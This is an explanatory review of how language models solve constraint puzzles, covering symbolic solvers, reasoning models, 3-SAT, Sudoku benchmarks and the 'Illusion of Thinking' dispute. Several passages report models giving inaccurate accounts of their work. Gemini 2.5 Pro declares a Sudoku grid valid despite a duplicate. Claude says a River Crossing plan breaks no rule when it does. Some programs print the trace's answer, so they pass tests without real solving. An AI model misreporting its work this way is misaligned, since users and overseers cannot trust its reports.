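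In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) tried to repair failed translations by sending the solver's error message back to the model. Their system chooses one of four solvers based on the type of problem. On the object-ordering puzzles from BIG-Bench, GPT-4 scored 71.3% with direct answers, 75.3% with a chain of thought and 87.6% with a solver. All of GPT-4's translations ran, so the solver's wrong answers came with no error message that could have prompted a repair.

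On LSAT puzzles, only 32.6% of GPT-4's translations ran. Repair raised that to 39.8%, but the share of running translations that gave the right answer fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. Error messages help a model write valid code, but that code can still describe the wrong problem.

### Which problems benefit

A solver can also make results worse. In Logic-LM's tests on chains of simple deductions about fictional characters, GPT-4 scored 98.8% with a chain of thought and 83.2% with a solver.

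*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o on three kinds of problem. The model either reasoned in a chain of thought or wrote a program, in Python with a solver library or in Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules. The table gives its accuracy in percent, using the best-scoring program prompt for each problem set, which slightly favors the programs.

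| Problems | Chain of thought | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.7 |
| GSM8K with the answer given and an input missing | 90.3 | 87.8 |
| GSM8K with larger numbers | 69.1 | 78.0 |
| Logic grids (ZebraLogic) | 28.2 | 71.7 |
| Science explanations (EntailmentBank) | 81.8 | 27.4 |

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem requires a lot of search and has few unstated assumptions. Logic grids fit because their clues contain all the relevant information. In EntailmentBank, the model must build a conclusion from facts in ordinary English, such as how plants absorbing carbon dioxide affects the atmosphere. A program must include every unstated assumption behind such sentences, and GPT-4o often left some out.

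GPT-4o solved 38.1% of the logic grids when asked simply for a Python program, and 71.7% when the prompt included one example that turned each clue into one condition. Without the example, it tended to write solving steps in code, so it had to do the planning that the solver was supposed to do. Even CodeLlama 13B, a small open model, solved 35.2% of the grids with Python and one example, more than GPT-4o's 28.2% with a chain of thought.

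The programs still solved fewer of the larger puzzles. GPT-4o's Python programs solved 75% of the grids with four houses and four attributes, compared with 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains of thought, but only 12.5% of the grids with six houses and six attributes. A larger puzzle has more clues to mistranslate. It also has more possible arrangements, about $1.4\times10^{17}$ for a six-by-six grid, so a simple solver can run out of time. The Prolog programs solved no puzzles at eight of the larger sizes, which suggests that they ran out of time, because translation errors alone would usually leave a few puzzles solved.

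### Reasoning models as translators

Most of that evidence comes from models that didn't reason at length before answering. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, four of them reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B, o3-mini and GPT-5. Each model either answered the problem itself or wrote a program to solve it, in plain Python or for the Z3 solver. There were 100 problems of each of four kinds: scheduling a meeting, planning a trip between cities, planning a day of meeting friends around San Francisco, and solving a logic grid. When a program failed or found no solution, the model could revise it up to five times.

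Models did worse when they wrote a program than when they answered the problem themselves in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, according to the paper's abstract. But the counts in its text, 12 of 16 for the reasoning models and 4 of 8 for the others, add up to 16. Either way, the disadvantage is concentrated in the reasoning models, which had become good at these puzzles by themselves. The result doesn't contradict He and Wang's, because their chains came from models that were worse at solving the problems. The prompts also differed, since the example from Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues showed only the format of the answer and no translated conditions.

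Programs did worst on trip planning. One sample problem requires 4 days in Madrid, 3 in Dublin and 2 in Tallinn on a 7-day trip. The stays add up to nine days and fit into seven only because a travel day counts for both cities, a rule that is missing from the problem statement. Madrid on days 1 to 4, Dublin on days 4 to 6 and Tallinn on days 6 and 7 works. A program that assigns each day to a single city finds no plan. This is the kind of unstated rule that He and Wang describe, and it may explain part of the result.

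Accuracy also fell as problems gained conditions. Leaving out meeting-time problems, which were easy throughout, in 10 of 12 combinations the Python programs scored less than half as well on the fifth of problems with the most conditions as on the fifth with the fewest. Search can't be the whole reason, since the programs did the searching. Translation errors could also contribute, because a model that translates each condition correctly 97% of the time would get every condition right in 74% of problems with 10 conditions but only 40% of problems with 30.

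The researchers read 80 programs that had run but found no plan or a wrong one. Most of the mistakes, including 95% of Qwen3's, were wrongly written conditions, such as a meeting time of 9:16 that should have been 9:18. Revision removed most crashes and most reports that no plan existed, but it couldn't correct a wrong plan, because the solver reported no error. The researchers caught these errors by checking each plan against conditions that people had formalized by hand, which a user relying on the model for the translation wouldn't have.

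### Solving the problem before translating it

Some of the programs in that study contained no conditions. The model had worked out a trip in its reasoning trace and written a program that printed it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, measured how often this happens in 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The problems involved scheduling meetings, planning days with friends, logic grids and Blocksworld. The prompts asked for a program in Python, for Z3 or, in Blocksworld, for a conventional planner.

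Another model, Gemma 4, labelled every paragraph of the traces that assigned, tested or ruled out values for the unknowns. Its labels agreed with a person's on 103 of 110 paragraphs. By this measure, 85% of the traces included some of the solver's work, which took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, those paragraphs alone contained a complete answer.

Most of this effort was wasted. The program usually searched from the beginning without using the answer in the trace, and it got the same answer in 88% of the cases where the two could be compared. The amount of solving in the trace had no detectable relation to whether the program was correct. On the days with friends, solving took 3,873 tokens per trace for the smallest third of the problems and 10,971 for the largest third. The token count therefore grew with the search, which handing the problem to a solver should prevent.

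The model did more of this solving when it wrote Python than when it wrote programs for Z3 or the planner. The difference was largest on the problems about planning a day of visits to friends, where Z3 can choose the order of visits but a Python program has to specify how to search for one.

In 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, the program took over something from the trace's answer. The researchers distinguish three forms.

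- 47 programs simply printed the answer.
- 88 fixed part of it, such as the order in which to meet friends, and searched for the rest.
- 28 did search, but in an order arranged so that the trace's answer would come out.

When the answer in the trace was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it were correct, and only one of the 13 that held part of it fixed was. Of the 84 programs that searched independently in these cases, 32% were correct. Another 37 printed the same wrong answer as the trace, perhaps because the model had misread the problem before writing either the trace or the program.

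These errors are hard to catch by scoring outputs. All 26 programs that printed a correct answer from the trace passed the test, although no solver had checked the answers. A benchmark that counts them as successful translations is partly measuring how well the model solves problems itself. However, GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 programs that printed an answer from the trace, all 40 in Python for the days with friends.

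The researchers tried warning the models not to solve the problem in their reasoning. Two versions of the warning each cut the share of the reasoning spent on solving by about a quarter and left accuracy unchanged. Putting five problems in one prompt shortened all the reasoning, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points.

Hiding the values worked much better. A sentence such as "John is busy from 9:30 to 11:00" became "Person2 is busy from T1 to T2", and the program received the real names and times only when it ran. Tokens used for solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance. The saving didn't always extend to the whole trace. Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer, apparently because more of it went into making the programs handle hidden values.

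Placeholders suit schedules because the times and names are separate from the rules for combining them. The researchers tested them only on the two scheduling sets, with Qwen and GPT-OSS. The guest list has no values to hide, because its four conditions are the whole problem. If Ann were called "Person1", a model could still work out that Person1 can't come.

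## Reasoning models that check and revise their own steps, since 2024

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write long reasoning that includes guesses, checks and corrections, and these models do it without a prompt that asks for steps. GPT-4o, which didn't have this training, didn't search in this way on 3-SAT problems, even when prompted to reason step by step. On one set of logic grids, the best score was 36% for an ordinary model and 81% for a reasoning model. Reasoning models often solve a problem in their traces even when a solver will be run on it afterwards.

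### Training on searches that include mistakes

Sel and colleagues had objected that worked examples in prompts contain no mistakes. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) raised the same objection to training data in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, since most text gives the solution to a problem and leaves out the mistakes made in finding it. They trained a small model on searches written out as text, including the mistakes, to see whether it would learn to search.

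The task was Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target can be any number from 10 to 100. In one problem, the player must make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A direct solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. A written search is much longer. It lists five possible first moves with the numbers each one leaves, then five follow-ups to each. It then returns to an early branch, where 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12, and finishes with 30 − 12 = 18.

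Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 such searches with twelve simple programs, all variants of breadth-first and depth-first search. Only about 57% reached the target, and the researchers kept the failures in the training data. They then trained two models of 250 million parameters from scratch, one on the searches and the other on clean solutions to all 500,000 problems.

On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of the problems and the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%, although the search-trained model had seen far fewer correct solutions. It could try many possible solutions in one reply, and a problem counted as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the text, so its higher score doesn't show that it chose better first moves. The result shows that a model can learn to search in writing and that this helps it solve more problems.

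The searching model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from. Those programs had exact arithmetic and a reliable record of the remaining numbers, while the model had to do the arithmetic and track the numbers itself, and made about two arithmetic errors per search.

Training the model further on its own successful searches added about 5 points, and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct and short searches added about 6. Gandhi and colleagues also tested the improved models on 10,000 training problems that the original programs had failed to solve when generating the data, and the models solved about 36% of them. They solved about 4% of 10,000 harder problems that none of the twelve programs could solve.

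These results come from a single number game played with only four numbers. With five numbers, a written search can run to 60,000 tokens, far more than the 4,096 the model could handle. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) builds on the method by placing the model's own failed search before each step of the correct solution, so the training text leads from a dead end to the right move.

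### Rewarding right answers

OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both companies used reinforcement learning on general-purpose models, so nobody has to write out searches as examples. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes the attempts that end correctly more likely. OpenAI has published few details of its method. DeepSeek has published more, and reported that a version of R1 trained this way, without any worked examples of reasoning, began to write longer reasoning and recheck its own steps.

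DeepSeek's training method compares several attempts at the same problem. If $k$ attempts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the method first works out how far each one lies from the average:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_j.$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. After a further scaling step, training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

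The reward during training depends mainly on the final answer, so an attempt that corrects a mistake receives as much reward as a flawless one. Attempts that include checking succeed more often on hard problems, so training makes checking more common.

This changes the arithmetic of accumulating errors. Dziri and colleagues' bound assumed that only luck could put a wrong result right. If a model still makes a mistake in 2% of steps but corrects half of its outstanding mistakes at each step, then $c=0.5$ in their formula, and the bound levels off at

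$$\frac{c}{c+\epsilon}=\frac{0.5}{0.52}\approx 96\%.$$

Training of this kind changes what a model can work out in writing much more than what it can work out before it starts writing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, studied seven small models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, including the original and versions trained for reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from a model's internal activations before the model had written anything.

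On medium-difficulty multiple-choice zebra puzzles, the probe on the original model was right 49.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% for always guessing the most common answer. Among the six later models, the probe's accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points, while accuracy after the models had written out their reasoning improved by as much as 33.2 points. Further experiments showed that this gain came from the content of the written steps, since extra computation alone did not produce it.

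### Logic grids

The best evidence on logic grids comes from *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle has $N$ houses and $M$ attributes, such as names, drinks and hobbies, with $N$ and $M$ both from 2 to 6. Each house has a different value for each attribute, so the values of one attribute can be ordered in $N!$ ways, and the grid has $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements before the solver reads any clue.

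One of the small puzzles has three houses and 216 arrangements. The people are Eric, Peter and Arnold, the drinks are milk, water and tea, and the hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
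6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

Clue 4 rules out the first house for the milk drinker and clue 6 rules out the second, so Eric is in the third and the cook is in the second. Arnold must then be in the second house, which leaves Peter in the first, drinking tea. The photographer isn't in the first house or the cook's, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener. The solver never has to guess, but must use the clues in a different order from the printed one.

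To make a puzzle, a program starts from a finished grid, lists every clue that is true of it, and deletes clues until removing any more would allow a second solution. Every remaining clue is necessary, so a solver who overlooks one can easily end up with a wrong grid.

The number of arrangements is a crude measure of difficulty, because a large grid with helpful clues can be easy. So Lin and colleagues also ran the solver Z3 on every puzzle 32 times and counted its conflicts, the points where it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by one deduction after another. Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than 20 conflicts or about ten million arrangements.

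All the models received the same prompt, which included one worked example and asked for reasoning before the answer. The table shows the percentage of puzzles with every cell correct, by number of possible arrangements.

| Model | All puzzles | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
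| o1-preview | 71.4 | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The o1 scores are slightly inflated because Lin and colleagues ran it three times and took the best result. That can't explain the gap on the larger puzzles, where o1 solved 78.0% and no ordinary model solved more than 4.0%. Making an ordinary model bigger helped mainly on small grids. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved 12.8% of all puzzles and the 405-billion-parameter version solved 32.6%, but the larger version still solved almost none with more than a million possible arrangements.

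Lin and colleagues also tried to close the gap without new training. They sampled 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o, and at least one was right for 69.1% of the puzzles, close to o1-preview's 71.4%. But picking out the right answer required knowing the solution, and voting over the samples solved only about 38% of the puzzles.

The 128 GPT-4o answers also used roughly 13 times as many tokens as one o1-preview attempt, because GPT-4o averaged 544 tokens per answer and o1-preview about 5,350 tokens of hidden reasoning. This fits the theoretical argument that one long chain can do work that many short ones can't, though the two models also differ in their training.

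Asking a model to check its answer helped much less than training it to do so. Lin and colleagues sent GPT-4o a second message that began "Your answer may be incorrect!" and told it to find and correct any mistakes. Its score rose from 31.7% to 33.0%, then fell to 32.1% after a second round.

o1-preview generated more hidden reasoning for harder puzzles. It used about 400 tokens per conflict (dead end) on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts. Beyond about 30 conflicts, the total stopped growing, and accuracy on the hardest puzzles was low.

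### What R1 does on 3-SAT

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and showed users only summaries, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether an answer came from one left-to-right chain or with help from a search program. Hazra and colleagues therefore concentrated on R1, whose full trace DeepSeek publishes. R1 also allows a cleaner comparison than o1, because DeepSeek made it by training V3 further, and V3 is one of the ordinary models in the same tests.

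The researchers used about 5,000 random formulas and checked every answer with a conventional solver. The accuracy of V3 and the other ordinary models fell to about 10% in the hard region near 4.27 clauses per unknown. R1 also did worse in that region, but it was still more accurate there than the ordinary models were on easy formulas. R1's accuracy barely depended on how many solutions a formula had, unlike that of the ordinary models.

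The group also tested two easier kinds of formula, 2-SAT and Horn. Random 2-SAT problems are hardest at about one clause per unknown, and the ordinary models did worse there, while R1 was nearly perfect throughout. R1 was also nearly perfect on Horn formulas, as the theory of written steps would suggest, since solving them takes no guessing.

In its traces, R1 uses many of the same techniques as conventional solvers. It sets a variable when a clause leaves no alternative, looks for variables that appear in many short clauses, and checks what a choice would force before making it. When it reaches a contradiction, it often identifies the choice responsible and returns directly to it, a technique called backjumping.

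One trace shows both the skill and its limits. R1 had set unknowns 4 and 6 to true and unknown 2 to false. One clause then required unknown 1 to be true and another required it to be false. R1 wrote that the conflict came from its choice for unknown 6 and changed it to false. But it kept treating unknown 3 as settled, though it had set 3 to true only after its original choice for 6. After a few more dead ends, R1 concluded that the formula might have no solution, although one existed.

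This mistake is one of several that Hazra and colleagues found in R1's traces. R1 sometimes overlooked a clause, working through 47 of 48, for example. It also gave up before finishing its search, so its failure to find a solution did not show that none existed. Its search was less orderly when the same problem appeared as a restaurant order rather than a list of clauses, which suggests that its ability to search depended partly on familiar notation.

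R1 made these mistakes on formulas with at most ten unknowns, while conventional solvers handle thousands without error.

### The same operations without an outside program

A reasoning trace on a constraint problem contains much the same operations as a tree of thoughts. The difference is who carries them out.

| Operation | Tree of thoughts | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a step | A program prompts the model for candidates | The model writes the next step it wants to try |
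| Recording the position | The program stores every partial solution | The model writes the position down or rereads earlier text |
| Judging a position | A separate prompt asks for a label or score | The model comments in passing, or just moves on |
| Going back | The program returns to a stored partial solution | The model writes that a step was wrong and resumes from before it |
| Stopping | The program's rules decide | The model decides |

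A reasoning model that searches within one text can reread why an earlier attempt failed and avoid the same combination. In Yao and colleagues' scheme, the model sees only the current partial solution, so it can't learn from failures in other branches. A reasoning model can also change its method midway, from trying values to looking for values that the constraints force, while a tree-search program keeps to a search order set beforehand. Gandhi and colleagues expected outside programs to remain more efficient in the short term but thought that a learned search might do better in the long run because training can improve it.

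Nothing outside a reasoning model guarantees that its record of its own steps is accurate. Lin and colleagues compare the way o1 returns to the clues with how the solver Z3 learns from conflicts, but the similarity is loose. Z3 stores each failed combination as a new clause and never violates it again, whereas R1 did not keep track of which values it had withdrawn.

Sudoku traces show the same weakness. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for visual Sudoku puzzles, examines the errors of two 2025 models. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes called a digit the only candidate for a cell when several remained, apparently because it had not updated its candidate lists after earlier placements. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed contradictions and wrote "My step 20 was wrong" and similar remarks before going back. It then reported that every row, column and box was valid, but column 6 of its final grid contained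 two 2s.

### Sudoku and other grid puzzles

Written search works best when the dead ends are short. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 puzzles chosen so that early guessing works poorly: 15 on 4 × 4 grids, 15 on 6 × 6 and 70 on 9 × 9. Twenty are difficult ordinary Sudokus, and most of the others add rules, such as lines along which digits must increase. Many of these variants start with few digits or none.

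The puzzle *Ascension* starts with an empty grid. An expert looks for a "break-in", a deduction that combines several rules and opens up the rest of the grid. The rules force the digits in five circled cells to increase from one to the next. The second digit must also equal the sum of three other digits and leave room for three larger ones, so it must be 6. An expert found this in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in about 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted the rules correctly but soon turned to trial and error, which failed because the empty grid allowed too many possibilities.

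In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, had the best score when models gave the whole solution in one reply. It solved 14 of the 100 puzzles, 11 of them 4 × 4. It was the only model to solve any of the 70 full-size grids, and it solved two. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved two of the 100 puzzles. The reasoning models did better, but mostly on grids small enough to solve by trial and error.

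In a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range, using 21 grid puzzles from Simon Tatham's collection. They generated five instances of each puzzle at each of four difficulty levels, so every percentage in the table is based on 105 instances. A program checked the final answers.

| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
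|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 solved 88 of the trivial puzzles and 6 of the hard ones. OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5.2 by the time of the other 2026 tests described here, so the last column shows how 2025 models performed.

On the hard puzzles, Kimi K2 used about three times as many tokens per attempt as GPT-5 (about 61,300 versus 19,900) but solved one puzzle, while GPT-5 solved six. To see how the models used their tokens, Berdoz and colleagues had other language models split the open models' traces into single claims, such as the value of one cell, and link each claim to the ones it followed from. They reported detailed results for one puzzle, Tents.

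Among traces that reached the solution, the extra length in longer ones came mostly from claims that checked the answer or surrounded it, not from the deductions that led to it. The correlation between length and the share of checking was 0.53. Some of that checking presumably makes the answers reliable, but a long trace isn't in itself a sign of careful search. The links are approximate, since people who inspected a sample of 200 found only 75.5% fully correct.

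Training a model to reason doesn't help with every kind of constraint. Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, asked small open models to set the output of generators in an electricity grid while respecting voltage limits, generator limits and the physics of power flow. Models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters satisfied about 55 to 60% of the constraints whether or not they had been trained to reason.

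That figure mostly reflects the easy constraints. On the smallest grid, one reasoning model kept every generator and 98.7% of voltages within their limits, but it satisfied the power-flow equations at only 7.5% of the connection points. Those equations require solving a nonlinear system to a fine tolerance, a task better suited to numerical software. The study included none of the large reasoning models, but it shows that the advantage found on puzzles may not appear in small models when the difficulty is arithmetic.

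### Effort settings, outside checks and the scores so far

Recent models let users choose how much they reason, so researchers can measure the value of long reasoning within a single model. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) uses 300 puzzles of 20 types, including Sudoku and puzzles about shading cells or drawing a single loop. A solver confirmed that each puzzle has only one solution. Waugh chose puzzles whose solutions rarely appear online, so models are unlikely to have memorised them.

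GPT-5.2 received the same request for a list of moves with every puzzle, and no help. With reasoning off, it solved 1 of the 300. It solved 2.3% at low effort, 9.3% at medium, 20.7% at high and 27.0% at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% at its default setting and 27.3% with extended thinking. Because the prompt stayed the same, these gains come from the long reasoning itself rather than from chain-of-thought prompting, and they account for nearly all the puzzles solved.

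In another condition, models could make moves on the board one at a time and ask a program which rule, if any, the position broke. With this help, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting solved 56.0% of 84 puzzles, up from 20.2% without it. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking improved only from 28.6% to 33.3%. Without extended thinking, it improved from almost 0% to 30.0% on a set of 30 puzzles.

A reliable check can therefore partly replace the model's own reasoning and, at least for GPT-5.2, add to it. Stechly and colleagues recommended this arrangement for GPT-4, in which the model proposes answers and a program checks them. It is slow and expensive, and GPT-5.2 cost \$9.74 per attempt in this mode. Timeouts and other technical faults affected 28 to 40% of its runs, so its exact score is uncertain.

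Scores varied widely between puzzle types. The best model solved all 15 Norinori puzzles, in which the solver shades cells in adjacent pairs, and 5 of the 15 Sudokus. It solved only one puzzle in each of the three hardest types.

The best score on full-size Sudoku-Bench grids rose from 2 of 70 in May 2025 to 18 of 70 (25.7%) in March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks. GPT-5 at high effort got the March score. Waugh's tests are also from March 2026, and the o1 and R1 scores on logic grids and 3-SAT are about a year older.

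OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since March 2026. The published scores are therefore a lower limit on what models could do in December 2026, and they don't show that any of these puzzles is still out of reach. The 2025 figures for small logic grids leave almost no room for improvement, since o1 and R1 already solved more than 97% of them. The scores most likely to be out of date are those for large grids and hard Sudokus, which rose ninefold in ten months.

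## The dispute over why reasoning models fail on the hardest puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) started a public argument over why reasoning models fail on large puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that the models' accuracy falls to zero once a puzzle passes a certain size, and suggested that the models had hit a basic limit. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution, which was true, and that others demanded extremely long answers, which was mostly wrong.

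### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues wanted puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red checkers on the left of a line and blue checkers on the right must swap places by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld.

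Tower of Hanoi is a serial problem. To find which disk to move next, a player can write the move number in binary and count the position of the rightmost 1 from the right. For three disks, the seven moves shift disks 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1. Each disk always travels round the pegs in the same direction, so a player who knows both rules never has to choose between moves.

The conditions in River Crossing interact, because each crossing changes who is on both banks and the rule about agents has to hold on each bank and in the boat. Checker Jumping also needs some foresight, because checkers never move backwards. With two of each colour, sliding both red checkers forward at the start leaves neither side a legal move.

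The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and between DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored about zero on the largest. The reasoning traces got longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter around the size where the models began to fail, although most traces were still far below the token limit.

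| Puzzle | Length of shortest solution | Roughly where reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, $N$ disks | $2^N-1$ moves | 8 disks, 255 moves |
| Checker Jumping, $N$ of each colour | $(N+1)^2-1$ moves | 4 of each colour, 24 moves |
| River Crossing, $N$ pairs | No single formula | 3 pairs, 11 crossings |
| Blocksworld, $N$ blocks | Roughly proportional to $N$ | 30 blocks |

Solution length doesn't explain the failures. The reasoning models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, but they failed on River Crossing puzzles that take 11, usually making an illegal crossing within the first four. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs in training because such puzzles are rare on the web.

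One of the paper's sample traces shows Claude making basic errors on River Crossing with two pairs. Claude rejected several legal crossings because it misapplied the rule about agents, then settled on a plan whose third crossing left one actor on the far bank with the other actor's agent. It reported that the plan broke no rule. The prompt contained a correct solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format.

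The most discussed result came from prompts that included a procedure for solving the puzzle. On Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same sizes with the procedure as without it. For Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the difficulty lies in carrying out the steps. It is weaker evidence for Checker Jumping, because the procedure in that prompt tries each legal move in turn and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still had to search.

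### Impossible puzzles, output limits and answers in code

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen, who says Claude Opus wrote most of it, correctly objected that the Apple researchers had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and had counted every answer to them as a failure. In the published version of their paper, the researchers cover at most five pairs and argue that their finding stands because most models already failed at three.

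Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, which take about 41,000 tokens. Eight disks take only about 2,600. Lawsen's first draft assumed that models rewrite the full list of moves at every step, which would use up the limit much sooner. In a later version, Lawsen withdrew that assumption and argued instead that models choose to stop early, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

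Some failures may occur because models cut their answers short, but the typical failure is an illegal move, not a missing one. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the first illegal move in an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle usually came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. The program is a standard textbook exercise, and nobody in the dispute doubts that the models can write it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

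Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length objection more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, though the exact point is uncertain because there were only ten attempts per size. The shorter requests may also have been harder in another way, because a model that sees a position from the middle of the solution has to work out how far along it is. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, often moving disks back and forth legally without ever finishing the puzzle.

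The same group repeated River Crossing with solvable puzzles only. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs when the boat held four people. This is weak evidence of planning, because a boat for four lets one pair ferry each of the other pairs across in turn, so no actor is ever without their own agent. For 100 pairs, that takes 197 crossings and no search. Shojaee and colleagues left those puzzles out because, they said, a boat for four changes the structure of the problem, which is a fair reason.

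Gemini struggled most with puzzles that had four or five pairs and a boat for three, especially those with five pairs, where it also used the most tokens. It had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a boat for two, although most models in the Apple study had failed at three pairs.

### Small errors over many moves

A model's accuracy can drop sharply as puzzles get larger without a sharp change in how the model works. Suppose a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It would then solve 94% of puzzles with six disks, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

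*The Illusion of Thinking* addresses part of this objection. Random token sampling could spoil a long answer, so the researchers had R1 always choose its most probable token. It still failed at eight disks, whereas with the usual randomness it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. Random sampling therefore wasn't the cause, but a model can also make small errors in its internal calculations.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that these errors come from attention, the operation that gathers information from earlier text. At each step of a repetitive task the model should attend to only a few tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. Over a long text the resulting errors add up until one of them produces a wrong token. If $c$ is the length of the task, they predict that a model completes it without error with probability

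$$a=\frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^{2}}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function, $r$ measures how noisy the model is on that task, and $q$ is roughly the number of plausible wrong directions. When $q=2$, the formula becomes

$$a=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With $r=0.0001$, accuracy is 98% for 50 steps, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at 100 steps would give about 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. The new formula predicts near-perfect scores on short puzzles, then a steeper fall than a constant error rate would produce.

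They tested it on eight repetitive tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1. In the Tower of Hanoi test, the prompt gave the binary rule for choosing the disk, and the model had to write the first $c$ moves for ten disks. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell with length much as the Apple researchers had found, and the curves fitted the formula.

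Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the models had the right procedure and made small mistakes in carrying it out. The formula's fit supports this but doesn't prove it. A variant in which errors build up more slowly with length fits the data about as well, so it's unclear how the errors accumulate. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt required it to use one fixed method.

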